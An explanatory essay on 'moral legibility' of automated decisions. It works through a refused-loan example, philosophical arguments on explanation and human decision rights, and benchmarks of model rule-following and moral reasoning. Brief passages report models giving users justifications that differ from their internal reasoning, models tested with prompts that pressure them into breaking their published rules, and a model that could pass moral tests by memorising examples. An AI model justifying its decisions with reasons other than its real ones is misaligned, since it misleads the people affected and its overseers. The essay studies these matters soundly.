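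An account can also help someone make sense of an event without being true. For this purpose, Rebera and colleagues treat truth as secondary to whether the account is coherent and fits the person's other beliefs. Someone refused a loan might feel better after reading that missed payments were the only reason, even though their postcode also mattered. Relieving distress is therefore a different goal from giving people an account they can check, and a lender could sacrifice one to achieve the other.

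### Must a human make the decision?

Susienka argues that accurate and well-explained decisions can still fail to respect human dignity. The argument is about high-stakes decisions by people with special duties to others, such as judges and doctors. Someone facing life in prison deserves to be sentenced by a person who appreciates what the sentence means for their life. Susienka calls this bearing the moral weight of the decision. In Susienka's view, leaving the decision to a machine denies the person what the philosopher Stephen Darwall calls recognition respect, the respect we owe people simply as persons.

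An explanation can't repair this, because the objection is to who made the decision and would apply even if human experts agreed with every result. Susienka adds that people who hand over such decisions also damage their own dignity, because they give up responsibility for themselves and their society. The paper concludes that people have a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, and that the public should discuss which ones.

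One objection to requiring a human decision is that human judges and doctors make mistakes. If a machine made fewer, insisting on a human would leave some people in prison who would otherwise be free. *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), a law review article, ends by considering a right to "a well-calibrated machine decision" instead. Someone who cares mainly about avoiding wrongful punishment would probably prefer that right, but it might not satisfy those who think punishment also expresses a community's judgement of a person.

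Having a human in the process doesn't guarantee respect either. An official who approves 200 machine recommendations a day can hardly appreciate what each one means for the person affected. By Susienka's standard, this official would fail to bear the moral weight of the decisions, as would one who let the machine decide alone. The right would therefore require officials to have enough time and attention for each case, which makes it expensive.

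The argument is less convincing for an ordinary loan, because a lender doesn't have a judge's duties towards the people it assesses. But an applicant who disputes a refusal could still reasonably want a person at the lender to take responsibility for it.

### From these arguments to moral legibility

Robbins is right that the need for an explanation comes from the decision and its consequences. When the consequences are serious, the other arguments support the three parts of the working definition of moral legibility to different degrees.

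An affected person should be able to learn which morally relevant considerations shaped the decision. Vredenburgh gives the best argument for this, which is that people can't influence or challenge a rule if they don't know the rule or the reasons for it. So a list of factors isn't enough. A loan applicant, for example, needs to know that the lender counts postcodes and what the lender believes they show.

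The person should also be able to check that the account is true. Vredenburgh points out that false explanations are useless or harmful to people who act on them. Lazar and Cheon add that people need a way to tell whether a decision-maker deserves its authority or their trust. These arguments don't require applicants to inspect a model themselves, so a check by an independent auditor could be enough if the applicants learn the result.

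Finally, the person should be able to judge and dispute the decision, which requires both a right to learn its grounds and a right to dispute it. Vredenburgh notes that someone refused state benefits can't use an explanation to overturn the refusal without an appeals process, and that the process is useless to people who don't know whether they should appeal.

| Part of the definition | Main support | Who would reject it, and why |
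|---|---|---|
| Learn the considerations | Vredenburgh: people need the rules and the reasons for them | Robbins: the explanation should go to the system's user |
| Check the account | Lazar and Cheon: authority and trust need evidence | London: tested reliability can be enough |
| Judge and dispute | Vredenburgh: people must be able to correct mistakes and unfairness | Taylor: outcomes are a better basis for judgement than a system's reasons |

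Karlan and Kugelberg would reject the first two parts as general rights but could accept them in particular cases. Lazar would support all three parts for the public but wouldn't always insist on them for the applicant. Susienka might accept them all and still object that a morally legible decision by a machine lacks respect.

Under this definition, the lender owes the applicant a true explanation that includes its reasons, and a chance to argue that those reasons are bad. Giving the applicant both doesn't make the decision justified. The lender might truthfully say that it deducts points for postcodes because this saves money, and the applicant might rightly call that unfair. But this is better than a polished justification written afterwards, because they would be arguing about the lender's real reason.

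### Other meanings of "legible"

Roboticists use "legible" to describe movement. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (2013), Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa call a motion legible if an observer can quickly and confidently infer its goal. They distinguish this from predictable motion, which is what the observer would expect if they already knew the goal. A robot arm reaching for one of two cups might swing wide to show which one it will pick up, although a straighter path would be more predictable. Legible motion shows the observer what the robot is about to do, but not whether the robot should do it.

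Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield apply the word "legible" to social norms in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (2018). They study "silly rules", such as some dress codes, which have no direct effect on anyone's welfare. These rules give people more chances to see whether their community enforces its rules, which can help newcomers and AI systems. A norm can be legible in this sense without a good reason behind it, whereas moral legibility is about the reasons.

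The Singapore Consensus's legibility principle is about people understanding AI agents. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott used the word for almost the opposite relationship, in which governments make people legible by giving them fixed surnames, mapping their land and recording them in standard categories. A credit score similarly reduces a loan applicant's circumstances to a few records that the lender can read, while the lender's reasons may remain hidden from the applicant.

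## Can AI systems be made morally legible, and how would one test it?

Designers have three main ways to build moral considerations into a system in a form people can read. They can write principles as explicit rules, fit a model to people's moral choices, or publish the values they want a model to have and train it on them. With all three, the considerations people can read may differ from those that determine the system's decisions, so a claim of moral legibility needs testing.

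### Principles written as rules

Formal machine ethics translates moral principles into logic or mathematics, so that a system can derive what it is allowed to do. *Toward equipping Artificial Moral Agents with multiple ethical theories* (2020) describes a format for writing down a whole moral theory. The designer specifies who counts morally, whether actions or consequences matter more, and which principles apply. Two example principles are that an action is immoral if it involves lying to someone who counts, and that an action is good if its consequences satisfy people's preferences.

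Suppose a system with the principle about lying has to decide whether to send the refused applicant a letter that mentions only the missed payments. It might reason like this:

1. The applicant counts morally.
2. The letter would give the applicant a false belief about why the lender refused the loan.
3. Deliberately giving someone a false belief is lying.
4. Lying to someone who counts morally is immoral, so the system must not send the letter.

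Anyone who disagrees can point to the line they reject. The lender might reject line 3, because every sentence in the letter is true. This is an example of what *Minimum Levels of Interpretability for Artificial Moral Agents* (Vijayaraghavan and Badea, 2023) calls the interpretation problem. A symbol such as "lying" can be interpreted in endless ways, so a system can reason flawlessly from a principle and still misapply it. If the designer uses a neural network to decide what counts as lying, that step is as hard to inspect as any other neural network.

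Designers also have to choose a moral theory. *Don't fear, the machine ethicists are here* (Scallan, 2026), a report on a tutorial in Manchester in November 2026, describes a proposal to treat moral theories as voters. Suppose three theories each rank the options of approving a loan, refusing it and referring it to a loan officer. A Borda count gives an option 2 points for each theory that ranks it first, 1 for each that ranks it second and 0 for each that ranks it last.

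| | Approve | Refer | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory A | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Theory B | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Theory C | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 3 | 4 | 2 |

The system would refer the application. The applicant could see every ranking, but the result also depends on which theories the designers included, and that choice needs a separate justification.

Scallan also describes work on SLEEC rules, which turn social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural expectations into precise requirements that engineers can check. One for the lender might be: "When the system refuses an application, it must state the grounds within seven days, unless a fraud investigation is under way." Such rules suit duties that people can specify in advance, but they are less useful for deciding how much a missed payment should count.

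### How much must people be able to read?

Vijayaraghavan and Badea propose a minimum level of interpretability for each kind of artificial moral agent, meaning a program that makes moral decisions with some autonomy. They list four levels, roughly in order of how hard they are to build:

- a black box
- a black box with explanations added afterwards
- a system whose learning process people understand formally
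- a system that gives an intuitive, step-by-step explanation of each major decision

The minimum level of interpretability a moral agent needs depends on how large it is, how many kinds of task it performs, and whether it starts from principles, learns morality from data, or combines the two. An agent that only learns from data could pass a test of its moral answers by memorising enough examples. Vijayaraghavan and Badea think people can trust an opaque agent if it combines built-in principles with learning. That seems too generous, because building in a principle doesn't prove that the agent will follow it in new cases.

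Their levels also describe what someone with access to the system can find out. The lender's points scale would reach the highest level even if the lender kept it secret from applicants. Interpretability makes moral legibility easier to achieve, but somebody still has to give the information to the affected person.

*Black Box Deployed* (2025) instead proposes judging language models by ten functional criteria, including "partial transparency" and context sensitivity. Its supplementary material illustrates all ten with ChatGPT-4o's answers to six scenarios. But the model had received the criteria beforehand, so its answers show little about how it would behave without them.

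### Models fitted to people's moral choices

Researchers can also ask people to choose between two options many times, then fit a model that predicts their choices. A common version is

probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(A) − u(B)))

where *u* is a weighted sum of each option's features. The weights are easy to read, and they seem to show what people value.

*Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* examined what such models miss. The researchers asked 20 members of the US public which of two patients should receive a kidney and why. Ten participants used thresholds or other non-linear rules. If someone thinks age matters only above 65, a model with a fixed penalty of 0.05 per year would predict that they choose a 30-year-old over an otherwise identical 40-year-old 62% of the time, and a 70-year-old over an 80-year-old equally often. This person would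 actually have no preference between the two younger patients but would clearly prefer the 70-year-old to the 80-year-old.

Participants also ignored some features to simplify hard decisions, or gave patients points for favourable attributes. Four changed their opinions during the interview, and six expressed uncertainty, sometimes because they wanted more information about the patients. A fitted model would treat a considered change of mind as noise. Thirteen participants thought AI could be useful in these decisions, but 17 wanted caution and substantial human oversight.

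The twenty interviews show that a model can predict a choice without representing the reason for it, though they are too few to show how common each way of deciding is. If the lender fitted its scale to loan officers' past decisions, the weight for a postcode would show that the officers tended to refuse people from that area, but not whether they had a good reason.

### Published values

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude describe how each company wants its models to behave. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values, including honesty and human agency, because more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. Both companies want models to reason from such principles. In Anthropic's constitutional AI method, introduced in 2022, a model criticises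 and rewrites its own answers according to written principles, and developers then train it on the improved answers.

Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, measured how closely models follow these documents. They extracted individual rules and wrote four prompts for each: a direct request, a realistic scenario, a borderline case and an attempt to pressure the model into breaking the rule. Another model judged whether each response complied. The score is

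compliance = 1 − Σ *wv* / Σ *w*

Here *v* is a rule's average violation, from 0 to 1, and *w* is 5 for rules with words like "must" and 1.5 for rules with words like "should". A model that breaks a "should" rule half the time and always follows a "must" rule scores 0.88, while one that does the reverse scores 0.62.

The results for "must" rules in each developer's own document were very different:

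| Model and document | Prompts with a violation | Rules broken at least once |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Model Spec | 36.2% | 70.7% |
| Claude Sonnet, Claude's constitution | 3.4% | 9.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude's constitution | 0% | 0% |

The comparison makes OpenAI look worse than it should. The Claude models also broke the Model Spec's "must" rules on about 19% of prompts, so that document seems harder to follow. The tested version of GPT-4o was also 16 months older than the tested version of the Model Spec. On a subset of the prompts, the newer GPT-5.5 had violations on 31.7%, compared with GPT-4o's 41.5%, but it still did worse than the Claude models.

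The measured violation rate also depends on the judge. On a sample of responses, GPT-4o's rate was 35.0% with the main judge, Claude Opus 4.5, and 22.5% and 42.5% with two others, but the models' ranking hardly changed. Extraction also sometimes removed qualifications from the rules, which made violations look more common. *SpecEval* (2025), an earlier study, likewise found a gap of nearly 20% between developers in how consistently their models followed their own guidelines.

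Outsiders can hold a developer to the values it publishes. But an adherence score doesn't show why a model complied, and neither document shows the refused applicant how this lender weighs a postcode. Rhodes and Singer also found that 68% of the rules in developers' documents were ones a model could follow or break in a single response, compared with 25% of those in financial conduct regulation. Regulations mostly bind firms, so testing the lender's model alone would miss many of the lender's duties.

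### Scoring the reasoning as well as the verdict

A model can reach an acceptable verdict for a bad reason. *MoReBench* (2025) therefore scores how models reason about 1,000 moral dilemmas. A team of 53 experts, most of them with doctorates, wrote 23,018 criteria for good reasoning and gave each a weight from −3 (critically harmful) to +3 (critically important). In simplified form,

score = 100 × weight of criteria handled correctly / total weight

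The calculation uses the absolute value of each weight, and a model meets a negative criterion by avoiding what it describes. Suppose a dilemma asks whether to tell the refused applicant about the postcode. The criteria might give +3 for recognising that the flag changed the outcome, +2 for considering how hard it is to move house, and −3 for advising the lender to hide the flag. A response that recognises the flag's effect and advises disclosure, but ignores the difficulty of moving, would earn 6 of the 8 available points, for a score of 75.

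The benchmark doesn't require a particular verdict. To check this, experts wrote high-quality arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 cases, and the opposing arguments scored about the same on average (0.53 and 0.55). Across 14 models, the reasoning met 81% of the criteria for avoiding harmful advice but only 48% of those for weighing considerations logically.

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that these results underestimate the models. When they asked three leading models to write scoring criteria, the models covered 84% to 89% of what the experts had included, whereas their ordinary answers had scored 68% to 72%. Zhu and Lazar also used models to rewrite the 44% of expert criteria that seemed too specific, which raised the average score from 70.9 to 89.3.

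The first result is good evidence that models know many relevant considerations and don't mention them all unless asked. The second is harder to interpret, because more general criteria are usually easier to satisfy. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, scored 89.0 after the rewrite, close to GPT-5.4's 89.9. Either the small model reasons about these cases almost as well, or the revised test no longer distinguishes good from adequate reasoning. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that writing criteria is a different task from weighing them in a coherent argument.

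### Performance and competence

A 2026 paper in *Nature* by Haas and colleagues distinguishes moral performance (giving acceptable answers) from moral competence (giving them because of the morally relevant considerations). An account of the paper from the University of Alabama at Birmingham, where one of its authors works, quotes the argument that competence is probably the best evidence that a model will perform reliably at scale.

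*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) summarises three obstacles from Haas and colleagues' paper. A model may imitate moral reasoning without doing it, which they call the facsimile problem. Moral questions also depend on many interacting considerations. And a model may answer from several incompatible moral perspectives instead of holding a stable position.

Most evaluations don't address these problems. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, criticise them for focusing mainly on whether models match human judgements. Kilov, Hendy and Guyot (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, tested more of the process, including whether a model notices that it needs more information. In their tests, several models did significantly worse than people at finding relevant facts hidden among irrelevant details.

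### Changes that shouldn't matter

Adding a morally irrelevant detail to a case shouldn't change which considerations a model identifies. Kilov, Guyot and colleagues tested this with 1,000 short cases in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026). They asked eight models to list the morally relevant features of each case with and without added emotional stories, irrelevant details or unrelated chat histories. A separate program converted the lists into numbers and measured how similar their meanings were.

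Average similarity was between 0.80 and 0.86, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 for unrelated cases. The additions often changed how many features a model listed, but apparently not their overall meaning. A much weaker model's scores were close to those for unrelated cases in several conditions, so the measure can detect failures.

An average similarity score could miss a failure that matters to one person. Suppose a model lists ten considerations, each with a similarity of 0.90 between the two versions. If one of them drops to 0.60, the average falls only to 0.87, even if that consideration is the postcode. Kilov and colleagues also point out that a model could pass by giving the same generic list for every case.

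A model may list the same grounds each time and still change its verdict. Zhu and Lazar cite work by Shaw and colleagues in which irrelevant emotional context shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases. A lender should therefore test both the stated grounds and the decision, for example by adding a sad but irrelevant story to an application and checking whether either changes.

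### Defending a verdict

Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, tested whether models could defend their verdicts on 200 difficult dilemmas. Their procedure was:

1. Record the model's reasoning, its verdict and the justification it gives the user.
2. Have a judge model identify the type of argument, such as an argument from consequences, and ask the standard critical questions for that type.
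3. Let the tested model answer.
4. Have two judge models score whether the answers are believable, relevant and sufficient.

For example, if the lender's model justified refusing the loan by predicting a default, the judge might ask how likely a default is and what other consequences a refusal would have. A model can score well with any verdict if its argument still holds after the judge's questions.

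At least one answer or part of the overall defence failed in 18.2% of the scored cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed in 54.8% of its cases and Llama 3.3 in 50.6%, and together they accounted for about two-thirds of the failures. The other seven models each failed in 1% to 13% of cases. Weak defences contained more hedging, but models contradicted themselves or abandoned their argument in only about 2% of all cases.

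A model is sometimes right to hedge. If an applicant shows that the postcode list is out of date, for example, the lender's model should qualify its argument. Henselmans and colleagues recognise this and call for tests in which an affected person can accept or reject the model's concession. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) proposes testing competence through structural conditions on the verdicts, without a human baseline. Henselmans and colleagues report that the models they tested fail conditions of this kind, so a model that can defend one verdict may still give verdicts that don't cohere with each other.

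The researchers also compared the models' reasoning with the justifications given to users. Depending on the model, the reasoning and the justification used the same type of argument in only 58% to 80% of dilemmas. Arguments from consequences appeared in about 8% of the reasoning and 16% of the justifications. A loan applicant might therefore be told about the risk of default when the model's reasoning was mainly about something else. Some of the difference may come from how the single judge model classified the arguments. For Claude and Gemini, the researchers also had only summaries of the reasoning.

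### Persuasion, and what people ask for

People tend to think highly of models' moral arguments. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* cites several studies in which participants gave more credit to models' responses in moral situations than to people's. Zhu and Lazar cite a 2025 study in which a model rivalled an expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise. There is also evidence, cited by Henselmans and colleagues, that leading systems are more persuasive in live debate than expert debaters who had prepared and had incentives to win.

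Approval, like satisfaction ratings, is a poor test of moral legibility because a persuasive model could convince the applicant that the refusal was fair without mentioning the postcode.

*Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) found that people want AI systems to justify themselves. It reports two experiments, each with 200 participants, using bail cases adapted from real US data. An AI or a human advised on bail in one experiment and made the decision in the other. In both roles, participants thought that AI and humans should justify themselves. They blamed AI and humans to a similar degree for bad outcomes, but gave humans more responsibility for carrying out and overseeing the task.

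The cases were hypothetical, and agreeing that an AI "should justify" its advice doesn't show what justification would be good enough. A defendant might want to know which facts counted against them, while a judge might want evidence that the advice is reliable.

### Can there be a benchmark for ethics?

LaCroix and Luccioni argue in *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics* (2025) that no benchmark can measure whether a system's decisions are ethically correct. A benchmark combines a set of cases with a measure of success, so it needs correct answers. Their argument has several parts:

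- Philosophers design moral dilemmas to expose conflicts between theories or intuitions, so the dilemmas don't come with correct answers.
- Surveys such as the Moral Machine Experiment, which asked people whom a self-driving car should spare, show what people say they prefer. They don't show what a car ought to do.
- A benchmark of correctness assumes that moral facts exist and that people can know them. Philosophers disagree about both.
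- Even if there are correct answers, no set of cases can cover all the rare situations in which a mistake would do serious harm.

They recommend measuring agreement with stated values instead, which forces developers to say whose values they are.

The point about surveys is convincing, and it applies to any developer that presents agreement with a majority as proof of ethical behaviour. The point about rare situations is weaker, because it applies just as much to tests of medical diagnosis, which are incomplete but still useful. The argument about moral facts shows only that a developer can't take them for granted, not that they don't exist.

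Moral legibility avoids much of this problem. People who disagree about whether using postcodes is fair can still agree on whether a postcode changed the system's decision and whether the applicant knows that it did. *MoReBench* and the tests by Kilov and colleagues and by Henselmans and colleagues also don't require a single correct verdict, though people must still judge what counts as relevant or as good reasoning.

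A test of moral legibility isn't completely neutral either, because somebody has to decide which considerations are morally relevant enough to disclose. The fairest solution is probably to include any that applicants, the lender or independent reviewers consider relevant, even if they disagree on how much each should count.

### A test for moral legibility

The test proposed here combines the working definition of moral legibility with methods from counterfactual testing, comprehension studies and research on moral argument. It isn't an established standard, and nobody has validated it as a whole.

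1. List the considerations that might matter morally.
2. Change each one separately, then in combination, and record whether the decision changes.
3. Compare the results with the account the lender gave the applicant.
4. Ask people who have read the account to name the grounds and say what the lender believes they show.
5. Have them dispute a ground, and check whether someone with authority reconsiders the decision.

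Step 2 gives these results for the refused applicant:

| Change to the application | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | Refused |
| Postcode not flagged | 52 | Approved |
| No missed payments | 56 | Approved |
| Both changes | 60 | Approved |

Changing only the postcode moves the score from 40 to 52. A letter that cites only the missed payments therefore hides a ground that alone reverses the outcome, although everything in the letter may be true. The tester can calculate

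disclosure = decisive grounds named / decisive grounds found

where a ground is decisive if changing it alone reverses the decision. The letter scores 1 out of 2.

The tester also needs to try combinations of changes. If the cut-off were 58 instead of 50, either record would be enough by itself to cause a refusal, so changing only one would leave the applicant below the cut-off, and neither would be decisive by this definition. In such cases, the account should name every ground in the smallest set of changes that would lead to approval. With a language model, the tester would have to repeat each run and compare how often the model refuses.

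These reruns can show that the postcode mattered but not why the lender uses it. To find out why, an auditor could compare the lender's stated reason with design documents from before the dispute. If the lender says flagged areas have more defaults, the auditor could also ask a critical question, such as whether this is still true among people with the same payment history. If nobody at the lender ever considered the matter, the lender can explain its use of the postcode truthfully only by saying so.

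A lender could meet the disclosure requirement by listing 200 factors in small print, so the test must include people reading the account. The tester should ask them an open question, such as "What would have changed this decision?", because asking directly about the postcode would reveal the answer. Some participants should receive the letter that mentions only missed payments. If they name the postcode as often as the other participants do, the answers are probably guesses.

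Factual and moral disputes need different checks. To test factual disputes, the lender can include trial applications with known mistakes, such as a postcode flagged in error, and count how many it corrects. A participant's moral objection, such as that an address is an unfair ground for a decision, has no agreed answer, so the reviewer can reject it and still pass. The tester checks whether the reviewer had the power to change the decision, responded to that objection and gave a reason.

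The results for naming the ground, disputing it and getting an answer should be reported separately, because an average can hide a failure. In an invented example, a tester asks 100 people to find and dispute the hidden ground, a postcode. 85 people name it, 60 of those submit an objection, and 45 of those receive an answer that addresses what they said. The success rates at the three stages are 85%, 71% and 75%, which average 77%, but only 45% of the participants completed all three.
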